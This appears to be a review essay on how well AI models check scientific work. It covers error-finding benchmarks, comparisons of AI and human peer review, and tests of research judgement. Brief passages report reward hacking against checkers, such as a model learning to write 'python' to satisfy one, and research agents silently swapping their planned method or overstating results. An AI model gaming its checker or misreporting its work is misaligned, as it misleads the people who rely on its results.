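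High recall also means less if a checker flags almost everything. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge whether reported errors were real, but only for an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so there is no precision figure to go with the 99% recall. In Litvak's test, the systems that found more planted errors generally made more comments. GPT-5.5 found 71 errors but made 512 comments across ten papers, and nobody assessed how many of the other comments were correct.

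Confidence scores are as unhelpful here as they are for reproduction. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott conclude that they are too poorly calibrated to show when a person can safely skip a paper. A checker with 99% recall could still save people a great deal of work if its few misses came with low confidence, but people can't currently rely on that.

The score also depends heavily on the choice of errors. The models found nearly all the errors in Litvak's first set, so he had to make the errors subtler over several rounds. His best score of 71 comes from a test he ran in June 2026, only weeks before Codex 5.6 Sol reached 99% on CRED, so the gap between those scores probably has more to do with the errors than with the models.

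The 21% and 99% figures can't be compared directly, because the 21% is for errors that really occurred in papers from ten fields, while the 99% is for errors from a codebook in one field. The fair comparison is within CRED, where the rate rose from 30% to 99%. That improvement is large enough to make the 21% badly out of date as a description of current AI, but it doesn't show that the latest models would find 99% of the errors that have led to retractions.

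### Machine learning papers, designs and logs

Policy evaluations use a fairly standard set of statistical methods, and their claims are mostly about data and regressions. Machine learning experiments can go wrong in other ways, such as through bugs in training code or leaked test questions. The closest equivalent to CRED for machine learning papers is a checker that Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues built from GPT-5 in *To Err Is Human* (2025). One copy of the model lists possible mistakes, and another removes false alarms from the list.

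To measure recall, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. It did best on mathematics (67%) and worst on cross-references (54%). To measure precision, they checked 316 problems it had reported in other published papers and confirmed 263 (83%). A recall of 60% is roughly what the CRED trend would suggest for a model from mid-2025. However, they told the checker to ignore experimental design and report only objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. It could therefore have found every such mistake and still approved an experiment that didn't support its conclusion.

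*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested that harder skill. The researchers took descriptions of experiments from highly rated machine learning papers and used a language model to introduce one flaw into a copy of each. For example, the edit might change a second factor along with the one under study, so that nobody could tell which had caused the result. A typical description has about 1,050 words, and the edit changes 2% of them. The model under test sees both versions and has to pick the sounder one. It is shown each pair in both orders and gets credit only if it picks correctly both times, so guessing would score 25%.

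Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 77.9% across 1,858 pairs. The older Opus 4.6, which Litvak had used in March 2026, scored about 43%. This suggests that checkers are improving quickly at judging machine learning experiments as well. The size of the gap is uncertain, because the team had removed pairs that a group of models found easy, which may have put those models at a disadvantage. The answer key is also imperfect. Based on a sample that people with graduate training reviewed, the team estimates that 86% of the pairs contain a real and important flaw, so a perfect checker might score well below 100%.

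Comparing a sound and a flawed version of the same description is also easier than checking a new experiment, which has no corrected copy, because the difference between the versions shows where the flaw must be. When the models instead rated each description separately from 0 to 100, all of them were less accurate. Opus 5 rated the sound version higher in 68.8% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The lower score from separate ratings is the better guide to how a model would perform on new experiments.

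The explanations show that the models often noticed the flaw but gave it too little weight or accepted the description's reason for it. Simple recall scores don't capture this weakness. Telling the models that one of the two designs was flawed improved their accuracy on difficult pairs, and naming the kind of flaw improved it further. This fits Wentworth's argument that confirming a known flaw is easier than ruling flaws out. The Economist article cites Alexis Akira Toda's similar finding in economic theory that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but can't yet reliably replace the person who suspects it.

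There is less evidence about code and logs, although a checker of AI-run experiments would mostly work from these. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a suitable test, in which an AI auditor has to identify corrupted claims in a research record. Running the same auditor on different kinds of record can show which kinds make errors easiest to catch. *DiscoveryAgent* also had eight researchers look for 36 errors planted in a machine learning paper written by an agent, four with the auditor's help and four without. With so few people, only a very large difference between the groups would be convincing.

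The CRED trend therefore has the same direction in machine learning, but the available tests don't show the same level of performance. Performance at finding objective mistakes in papers seems to follow a similar trend. Performance at judging whether a design supports its claim started lower but is improving quickly, and there is too little evidence to establish a trend for checking code and logs.

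### How people and models can fool a checker

The way a piece of work is presented can mislead AI checkers. Ananya (2026), in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, reports for Science News that AI might relieve the crisis in peer review but brings its own problems. Ebadian and colleagues found that models tended to prefer a flawed design if it was more specific, more open about its procedure or closer to common practice. One model chose a design that leaked some of the right answers into training, and explained that the proposal at least disclosed the leak. Another objected to leaving certain failures out of a success rate, but praised the same choice when it saw the two designs in the opposite order.

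Ebadian and colleagues weren't trying to deceive the models, but an author who was could add detail and cite standard practice without improving the experiment. If authors can choose the checker, they may not need to change the paper at all. *RECLAIM* cites a study in which AI models judged papers by an AI research system. The share rated as comparable to human work ranged from 14% to 82%, depending on which model judged them.

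Training an AI researcher to satisfy a checker can cause the same problem, as it did with the model that learned to write "python" in its answers. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automatic checkers for robots, adds that a checker's mistakes tend to average out only over work produced without access to its scores. The recall figures above all come from tests in which the producer had not trained against the checker, so they probably overstate how well a checker would catch errors made by an AI trained to satisfy it.

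### What recall means for the results that pass

Recall is the share of errors that a checker finds, but people who rely on a checker mostly want to know how many of the results it passes are flawed. That also depends on how many were flawed to begin with, known as the base rate. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 results, of which 200 are flawed, and the checker wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones. Of the 800 sound results, 720 pass. With a recall of 30%, 140 flawed results pass as well, so 140 of the 860 results that pass, or about 16%, are flawed. In general, the flawed share of what passes is

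*b*(1 − *r*) / [*b*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

where *b* is the base rate, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of sound results that the checker wrongly flags.

| Recall | Flawed share of what passes, if 10% were flawed | If 20% were flawed | If 84% were flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.0% | 16.3% | 80.6% |
| 83% | 2.1% | 4.5% | 50.2% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 5.6% |

If 20% of results are flawed, the improvement in recall from 83% to 99% cuts the number of flawed results that pass from 34 to 2 per 1,000 results checked. Someone who wants to build on the results might then be able to trust most of them instead of having to recheck them all.

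The other two base rates are loosely based on the Economist article. The 84% is the share of the Zurich project's AI-written papers in which an AI checker reported a severe error. The 10% is the share of 100 papers accepted by leading economics journals in which AI models and a human reviewer found a grave error. The article warns that the two exercises aren't directly comparable, and both figures depend on the checkers being right. Still, the table shows how much the quality of the original work matters. If a checker had 83% recall, few of the results it passed would be flawed in work of the journals' standard, but half would be flawed in the AI-written collection.

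In the example with 200 flawed results, a checker with 99% recall still flags 278 results, 80 of which are sound. Someone has to review the flagged results, or the project loses a tenth of its good work. A company that can cheaply repeat its experiments may accept that loss, but it would be more serious if the sound results included a warning that a model was unsafe.

### Errors that nobody thought to plant

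All these calculations assume that the checker's recall is the same on real errors as on the test, which the test can't establish for kinds of error it doesn't include. Suppose that 40 of the 200 flawed results have a kind of error that isn't in the codebook, and that the checker misses all of them, as every system missed the seven deletions in Litvak's test. If the checker still finds 99% of the other 160, about 42 flawed results pass. They make up 5.5% of everything that passes, about twenty times the 0.3% that the test score implied.

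Progress on the test would then overstate progress in practice. If recall on known kinds of error rose from 83% to 99%, the calculated share of flawed results would fall from 4.5% to 0.3%, but the real share would fall only from 8.5% to 5.5%. Even perfect recall on the test would leave the real share at about 5.3%.

AI research agents can also depart from their plans, which is a different kind of mistake from a wrong sign or a faulty table. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes one attempt in which an agent was told to combine two particular methods for planning in a simulated world. When training proved too slow, the agent replaced the planned method with a simpler, more familiar one. A paper about such an experiment could contain correct numbers and sound statistics even though its results had nothing to do with the original idea. A checker would have to compare the code with the plan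 to notice the change.

Now that someone has described this kind of mistake, other researchers can plant it in their tests. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott expect their codebook to keep growing, and compare it to the International Classification of Diseases, which has been revised many times. But a new kind of error can be added only after somebody has noticed it, so if AI systems start to make different mistakes as they improve, the tests will always lag somewhat behind.

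Tests that use errors from real papers, as in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, don't depend on the test designer's imagination, but they include only errors that somebody caught. Litvak considers estimating the real mix of errors from what the checkers find. If they catch only 10% of a certain kind, then for every one they report in real papers there are probably ten. He notes that this doesn't work for kinds of error that no checker can find, because there is nothing to multiply. Having one AI attack another's work doesn't reliably reveal such errors either. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes this way of checking economic theory, warns that both AIs may make the same mistake.

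A more direct way to find out what a checker misses is to re-examine a random sample of the results it passed, using a slower method such as a new experiment. In the example, a sample of 100 would be enough to tell the two situations apart. The chance that it contained no flawed results would be less than 1% if 5.5% of the passed results were flawed, and about 75% if only 0.3% were. The slower method has to be reliable, though, and asking experts may not be enough. *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* reports that when specialists checked claims from AI-written reports in their own fields without assistance, they were right on only 60.8% of the claims whose answers the researchers already knew.

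## Comparisons of AI and human reviewers on the same papers

Tests with known errors measure how much an AI checker finds, but deciding who should do the checking also requires knowing how much human experts find. A checker that finds 60% of the errors in a set of papers would be a poor substitute for experts who find 90%, but a great improvement on experts who find 20%. Researchers therefore give people and AI the same papers and compare their reviews. They usually use peer review, in which specialists read a manuscript and write a report for its authors or a journal editor. Reviewers seldom rerun anything, but they look for errors, ask whether the evidence supports the claims and often comment on importance, so their reports cover the upper three levels of checking.

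### Paid experts against Claude

Journal reviewers are mostly unpaid and short of time, so an AI that outperforms them hasn't necessarily outperformed careful experts. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) instead compares AI reviews with those from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays specialists from other universities to comment on manuscripts before they are submitted to a journal. The specialists have to read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice, and good work can earn them another paid assignment. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high. The study covers all 124 eligible manuscripts submitted from 2019 to 2026 and their 134 human reviews.

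Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript once under each of two conditions. In the matched condition, it had the manuscript and the human reviewers' guidelines, but no tools. In the tuned condition, it had a prompt written for the task and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews without being told which was which. It judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 chose it both times.

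GPT-5.5 preferred the tuned AI review in 132 of the 134 pairs, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). In the other two pairs, its choice changed with the order of the reviews. GPT-5.5 also compared the reviews in seven areas, according to Sina's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper. The AI won every comparison on weaknesses, methods and sources, 99% of those on figures and tables, and 92% each on theory, framing and communication. The AI reviews scored an average of 8.7 out of 10, and the human reviews averaged 6.0.

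The gaps were largest on the more laborious parts of reviewing. Human reviews scored 2.95 on figures and tables, which many didn't mention, and AI reviews scored 7.57. On sources, human reviews scored 4.73 and AI reviews scored 9.55, but most of that lead came from web search. Without it, the AI won only 62% of comparisons on sources.

### Whether the judges were fair

To test whether an AI judge simply prefers text that sounds like AI, King and Worthington had Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in its own style while keeping their points. GPT-5.5 still preferred none of them, and their average score fell from 5.93 to 5.87. The AI reviews also won all 44 pairs in which the two reviews were of similar length. When Claude and GPT took turns as reviewer and judge, the AI reviews won over 90% of the comparisons whichever model was judging. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts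 in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had based its overall ranking on the reviews alone, but that giving it the full manuscript made almost no difference.

These checks make a preference for AI style an unlikely explanation, but they don't rule out a shared view of which points are worth making. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, raises this objection, citing research on AI models thinking alike. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, found that the criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21%, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. GPT-5.5 may have preferred Claude's reviews partly because they raised the points it would have raised, and rewriting the human reviews in another style would not remove that advantage.

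King and Worthington also asked three former journal editors to compare ten pairs each. The editors chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. They agreed with GPT-5.5 more often (87%) than with each other (80%), which Sina emphasizes, but GPT-5.5 almost always chose the AI review, so the 87% only repeats the 26 out of 30. Agreement between editors can only be measured on pairs they both saw, so the 30 judgements probably cover only ten pairs.

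The editors hadn't read the manuscripts, and Li doubts that they could judge the scientific depth of the reviews. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. They could tell whether a review was clear and thorough, but would have had trouble noticing if it was mistaken.

### Who makes more mistakes

The audit of incorrect claims is better evidence, because it compares the reviews with the manuscripts. King and Worthington split the human reviews and the matched AI reviews into individual claims and hid who had written them. A model then looked for evidence against each claim in the manuscript. It marked 152 of 956 human claims as wrong (15.9%), compared with 57 of 1,039 assessments of AI claims (5.5%). By Sina's account, 64.2% of the human reviews contained at least one mistake, compared with 37.1% of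 the AI reviews. The AI reviews contained slightly more claims on average, so they didn't make fewer mistakes by saying less. When people rechecked 90 of the verdicts, they agreed with 87, and the other three had wrongly counted against Claude.

The audit counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it, for example when a reviewer complained that a robustness test was missing but the manuscript included it. The audit therefore mainly measures how carefully the reviewers read. A criticism based on a misunderstanding of the field's methods could pass, because the manuscript may contain nothing to refute it.

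Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms that AI and human reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each criticism was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. On a combined measure of all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% and the top-rated human reviewer of each paper scored 48.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro scored about the same as the top-rated human. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the top-rated human, but they scored as well or better because their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported.

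Most of the incorrect criticisms came from not knowing a subfield's conventions, losing track of material in long papers, or exaggerating minor problems. King and Worthington's audit would catch the second of these far more reliably than the others, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Claude had also improved between versions 4.5 and 4.8, and the top-rated human is harder to beat than the average one. But an editor can't know in advance which reviewer will be rated highest, so GPT-5.2's practical advantage over a typical reviewer is larger than its 11.8-point lead suggests.

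### Why the results disagree

King and Worthington cite two other comparisons from 2026, with conflicting results. Rajakumar and colleagues studied 119 articles at the medical journal *BMJ Open* and found that the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Zancanaro and colleagues studied 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal. Two editors, who didn't know which reviews came from AI, rated the reviews by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

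The results differ partly because the studies measured different things. The *BMJ Open* result covers the range and detail of the points raised, while the cardiology editors rated the quality of the reviews. AI could do worse on the first measure and better on the second, because individually good reviews can still repeat each other.

Results also depend on which model researchers use and how they use it. Kim and colleagues found clear differences between three leading models on the same papers, and the name "ChatGPT" has covered many models. King and Worthington had expected a mixed result, based on research with earlier models. ChatGPT's worse performance than human reviewers at *BMJ Open* is therefore weak evidence about how Opus 4.8 would perform at its highest reasoning setting.

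The comparisons also differ in who judges the reviews. Authors know their papers better than any editor and can tell which criticisms are valid. In a study by Lemberger and colleagues (2026), authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness, according to Li. They also preferred using AI to check their own manuscripts before submission over using it to replace human reviewers. Li concedes that authors may favour whichever review would require less work from them. That can't fully explain their preferences, since authors preferred the AI reviews in the largest trial so far.

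### An AI review for 22,977 papers

AAAI-26, a major AI conference, added one AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The system examined each paper in five stages, from the definition of the problem to the significance of the result, and then criticised and revised its own draft. It could run short pieces of code and search the literature. It produced all the reviews in less than a day at under $1 per paper. The organisers labelled the AI reviews, left scores out of them and kept all the human reviewers.

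Authors and committee members rated AI and human reviews on a five-point scale from −2 to 2, and scored the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria. The AI reviews were furthest ahead on identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points) and raising points that the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). But respondents thought the AI reviews more likely to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38), contain technical errors themselves (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). Their ratings on mistakes were closer to the findings of Kim and colleagues than to those of King and Worthington.

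Among the committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. The most frequent complaint in written comments was that the AI judged novelty and significance poorly. Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* similarly describes AI as strongest at finding inconsistencies that anyone can check and weaker at judging importance.

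Only 13.8% of the committee members said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. This figure matters more than the ratings for judging AI as a checker, but it has several possible explanations. Human reviewers may already have found the serious problems, the AI's additional points may have been minor, or committee members may have given good points too little weight.

The trial is also less comprehensive than the number of papers suggests. The survey was voluntary, and only 2,009 of the 5,834 responses were about AI reviews, so at least 91% of the AI reviews received no rating. Respondents also knew which reviews came from AI. The human reviewers were probably weaker than those compared with rapidPeer, because the conference had nearly tripled its committee in a year, to over 28,000 people, to handle twice as many submissions. Still, this comparison is the closest to machine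 learning experiments, since King and Worthington's manuscripts came mostly from the social sciences.

### Helpful reviews and false results

Suppose two people review a paper about the two-point gain in school mathematics. One writes two pages of accurate advice on missing citations, unclear figures and extra analyses. The other asks in one line whether the worked solutions contain questions from the benchmark. The first review would probably be judged better in most of King and Worthington's seven areas. If the solutions do contain benchmark questions, only the second reviewer has found the reason to disbelieve the result.

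King and Worthington had no answer key for their manuscripts, so they couldn't count how many false results the AI and human reviewers each caught. They also didn't measure whether authors' revisions improved the papers. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) separates helping authors from deciding what to publish, and considers King and Worthington's results relevant only to helping authors. Under the rapidPeer guidelines, reviewers are not supposed to focus on whether a paper meets a particular standard. Kim and colleagues' specialists judged whether criticisms were correct, but all 82 papers were later published, so reviewers had few chances to catch a fatal flaw.

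One way to compare AI and human reviewers is to plant errors in papers and see how well each finds them. Brian and colleagues (2026) did this with clinical trials. Li agrees that AI is good at finding errors, but objects that the exercise has little in common with ordinary review in the life sciences. The exercise is much closer to deciding whether to believe an experiment, so it tests that skill better than asking people which review they prefer.

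Most of these reviewers also worked from a manuscript, which limits what the comparisons can show. If authors don't know that test questions leaked into their training data, their paper won't mention it, and neither a person nor an AI can find the leak by reading the paper. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, argues that rerunning an analysis is a far stronger check than a tired reviewer's skim through the methods section. Outperforming people at reviewing manuscripts therefore doesn't show that AI is better at checking experiments from their code and logs.

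AI may have a larger advantage in checking code, because human reviewers often lack the time to inspect it. Kim and colleagues gave their AI reviewers the code for the 74% of papers where it was available. One AI reviewer noticed that a program for simulating molecules passed a matrix to a standard solver without checking that the solver could handle it. The reviewer then ran a small example, and the program failed. But one of the AI reviewers' main weaknesses was losing track of material spread over many files, and the papers came with an average of 297 code files each.

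## Tests of judgement where there is no answer key

An author can check whether a paper lacks a robustness test by reading it, but reading it won't settle whether the result is worth building on, or which of two projects deserves the next four months. People who expect judgement to stay with humans mainly point to questions like these, which several research groups put to AI models in 2026. The models did little better than guessing when the right answer was whatever experienced researchers preferred, but the best model did better than the experts when later experiments showed who had been right.

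### Ninety-two pairs of safety proposals

Baig and colleagues built TASTE to test whether a model can tell which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. They started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that could have led to those proposals. The team added some questions of its own, then narrowed the set to 45. Opus 4.6 then wrote three new proposals for each question, 135 in all.

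Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience graded the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them read each set of three proposals alone, then formed two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their grades. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched that of a colleague in the other pair 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Agreement was 49% after discussion, and 59% when only strongly confident judgements from before the discussions were counted. Among strongly confident judgements made after discussion, it was 68%. The comparison was always with someone from the other pair, so the improvement isn't just the result of partners persuading each other. But the 68% comes from only 65 of the 353 comparisons made after discussion, and agreement on the rest was no better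 than chance.

Transcripts of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. Most often, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise (23% of cases), or they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently (21%). In another 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal.

The team kept only pairs where a strongly confident researcher had graded one proposal at least two points above the other, and used no proposal in more than ten pairs, which left 92 pairs for the benchmark. The benchmark treats the confident researcher's preference as the right answer, and the team estimates that other researchers would agree with it 77% of the time. Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement on the 50 pairs that another researcher had graded in full.

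None of the 19 models tested came close. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best with 60%, while Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%. The margin of error is about ten points either way, so Fable 5 is only just distinguishable from a model that guesses. Even that difference may be luck, because the best of 19 guessing models would score about 60% on average. The 19 scores average 52% and vary by about as much as guesses would. The best evidence that Fable 5 has some skill is that its score rose from 48% at the lowest effort setting to 60% at the highest.

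Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026, in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance, and Astra scored below it. The test has so few pairs that a score somewhat below 50% may be bad luck, but the rerun gives no sign that newer models are catching up.

### Whether noise or haste explains the gap

Random errors in the labels would not explain why Fable 5 did so much worse than the researchers, because they pull every score towards 50% by the same proportion. The researchers scored 27 points above chance and Fable 5 scored 10, and better labels would raise both without changing the ratio. If the label and the second researcher's opinion are equally accurate and err independently, their 77% agreement means that each is right about 87% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). Fable 5's score then means that it is right about 64% of the time. Fable 5 also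 scored only 64% on the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers agreed with the label, which is where noise should be lowest.

The small sample is a more serious problem than the noise. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, and excluding them leaves 52 pairs. On those, Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%. A gap of eight points on 52 pairs could easily be due to chance.

Critics have also objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time. The researchers had 90 minutes to read 15 proposals and an hour to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. The models answered without searching the literature or discussing the proposals with anyone. More time might well improve the human labels, but it's less clear that it would help the models. Only Fable 5 improved with effort both when comparing proposals and when grading them one at a time. Discussion may not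 help models much either. In *rTaste* (2026), AI agents proposed cheap experiments and forecast the outcomes, and a simulated research team proposed no measurably better experiments than a single agent using the same model. Still, the human score on TASTE comes from researchers who had discussed the proposals, and nobody has shown that a researcher working alone would beat the models.

Some of the models' errors look like ones that developers could correct. Both people and models had instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question. Yet when two proposals shared a question, 42% of the models' explanations depended on how well the proposals answered it, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised the average score of five leading models by 17 points on the 18 pairs that shared one. On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 scored 69% with the questions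 visible and 61% with them hidden, while the researchers scored 76%.

Some models' judgements also depended on the order of the two proposals, which suggests that those judgements weren't settled. Swapping the proposals moved these models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 points, and *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports that a swap changes many models' answers to its own questions about taste.

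### Designs that models approve too easily

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models whether an experiment could test its own hypothesis. Researchers may agree on this even when they disagree about which project is more important. From 35,209 submissions to the ICLR conference, the team selected papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and gave similar soundness scores, and dropped those with middling scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro then extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper, leaving out the results. The final set has 641 proposals with high soundness scores and 458 with low ones.

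On average, twelve models approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals. When Ho and colleagues told the models to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, that rate fell to 19.9%, but the approval rate for sound proposals also fell, from 91.8% to 36.2%. GPT-5.4, which had been the most accurate model, rejected every proposal under this instruction.

The 74% overstates the models' weakness, because much of it comes from how readily they approve proposals, which different instructions can change. When sound and unsound proposals are weighted equally, the models were right 59% of the time with the ordinary instructions and 58% with the strict ones, where guessing would give 50%. On average, then, stricter instructions didn't help them tell good designs from bad ones. They did help Opus 4.6, which went from 63% to 69%, so a company would have to tune the instructions for each model.

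The labels are also flawed, because the conference reviewers had read the full papers and a good plan carried out badly could count as unsound. Ho and colleagues therefore had twelve machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone. The models still approved 64.8% of those the researchers considered unsound. But only one researcher judged each proposal, so nobody knows how often a second would have disagreed.

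All twelve models date from early 2026 or before. One of them, Opus 4.6, also did badly on the planted design flaws in *Tampered ML*, where Opus 5 later did far better. Newer models would therefore probably do better on SoundnessBench too, and its figures are a poor guide to current AI.

### Finished engineering and rejected papers

TASTE and SoundnessBench cover only the proposal stage. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, followed agents through to a finished paper. They took the research questions from two papers that other researchers had submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet made public. An agent running on Opus 4.8 worked on each question for up to six days with a $3,000 budget for model use. The researchers who had written the original paper then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and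 colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer because the original paper isn't public, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question.

The agents completed all of the engineering without human help. The reviewers gave the two papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had proposed directions much like those of the original authors, but tested them on small datasets that were artificial or assembled by hand. They presented negative results as real findings even though the experiments were too small to support them. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

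The agents' response to criticism matters most for the question of checking. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the same faults that human reviewers later did. In dozens of rounds of revision, an agent's own review never recommended acceptance. The agents misjudged how to respond, adding caveats and carrying on in the same direction. However, the AI reviewers had no good papers to assess, so it is unclear whether they would have rejected those too.

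Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. A second attempt at one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, reproduced nearly all of the failures, so they probably aren't specific to one model or its tools. Newer models still disappoint people who give them real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees.

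### Choosing experiments when a score decides

Jaffe and Sherburn designed TasteVal to separate choosing experiments from carrying them out. The model under test acts as the Researcher, which describes each experiment in words, reads a report of the result and decides what to try next. A second model, always Opus 4.8, writes the code and runs it. The eight tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. Each ends in a score on test data that the Researcher never sees, although it sees scores on similar data as it works. An attempt can use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor.

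Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, many of them from leading AI companies and universities, to do the same job under the same conditions. The experts prepared by reading the relevant literature for 4 to 16 hours and couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret them. At least two attempted each task, and the better attempt set the standard for the models. The main measure is the compute multiplier:

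multiplier = computing the expert needs to reach a score / computing the model needs to reach the same score

If an expert took 40 hours to reach their final score and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Each of its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

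The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025, and has doubled about every three months since. But the quality of their final results, regardless of the computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Recent models have therefore improved much more at reaching an expert's level quickly than at surpassing it. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for new ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most tuned or combined published methods, some changed one, and none contained a component new to the literature. The same was true of the experts' submissions.

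A model can have a high multiplier and still interpret results poorly. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that models are worse than the experts at deciding whether a result is significant.

A checker needs this skill to assess a two-point gain, but TasteVal gives it little weight. TasteVal's scores are quick to obtain and have little noise, so if a model accepts a false improvement, the next few experiments will often expose the mistake. Someone deciding whether to believe a finished result may get no such correction. The 2.3 is strong evidence that AI can choose experiments efficiently, but much weaker evidence that it can tell which results to trust.

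### Next steps that had already failed

Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* describes a test of research judgement in which a model chooses the next step in a project and Anthropic compares that choice with a person's. Where the person's choice had gone wrong, one model's was better 51% of the time and a later model's 64%. Models beat strong human choices only about 20% of the time.

Anthropic's way of sorting the cases would produce a split like this even between two equally good researchers. If we pick cases where one researcher chose badly, the other will usually look better on them, and will usually look worse on cases where the first chose well. A model as good as the researchers should therefore win well over half of the failed cases, so 51% is a weak result and 64% is a better one. It should also win fewer than half of the strong cases, so winning 20% of them is not as bad as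 it sounds.

Whether the later model beats people overall depends on how often people choose badly. Suppose that every human choice is either a failure or a strong one, and that the model wins 64% of comparisons with failures and 20% of comparisons with strong choices. It would then beat people overall only if they failed more than 68% of the time. It could still be valuable as a second opinion, but only if someone could recognise the likely failures before knowing the outcome.

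### Opinion and outcome

| Test | What the AI judges | What decides who is right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASTE | Proposals | Researchers' preferences | 60% at best, against about 77% for researchers |
| SoundnessBench | Proposals | Conference reviewers, and experts for a subset | Models approve 74% of unsound designs |
| Shadow evaluations | The agent's own experiments and results | Authors of the original papers | Both papers rejected |
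| TasteVal | Which experiments to run and what to conclude | Score on hidden test data | 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempts |
| Next-step test | The next step in a project | Comparison with a human choice of known quality | Model better in 64% of failed cases, about 20% of strong ones |

Only the shadow evaluations and TasteVal involve results, and in both the AI works with experiments it chose itself. None of the five tests requires a model to judge someone else's finished experiment. They measure something closer to research taste than to checking, so the case for lasting human judgement is much stronger for choosing projects than for deciding which results to believe.

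The models do poorly on the three tests judged by expert opinion and best on the one judged by a score. The contrast is clearest in models that were tested both ways. On four of the TasteVal tasks, Opus 4.5 had a multiplier of 0.14, and Opus 5, released eight months later, had 1.12. On TASTE, the same two models scored 54% and 51%. As verifier's law would predict, Opus 5 was eight times better at choosing experiments by this measure but no better at predicting researchers' preferences.

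But TasteVal also gives a model many rounds of feedback, while TASTE asks for a single answer. To see how much the feedback matters, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of the four tasks in which the Researcher wasn't told how scoring worked and never saw a score. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had been able to see their scores. Opus 5's multiplier was still more than nine times Opus 4.5's. Feedback may therefore account for about half of a model's efficiency, but it doesn't explain why newer models are so much better.

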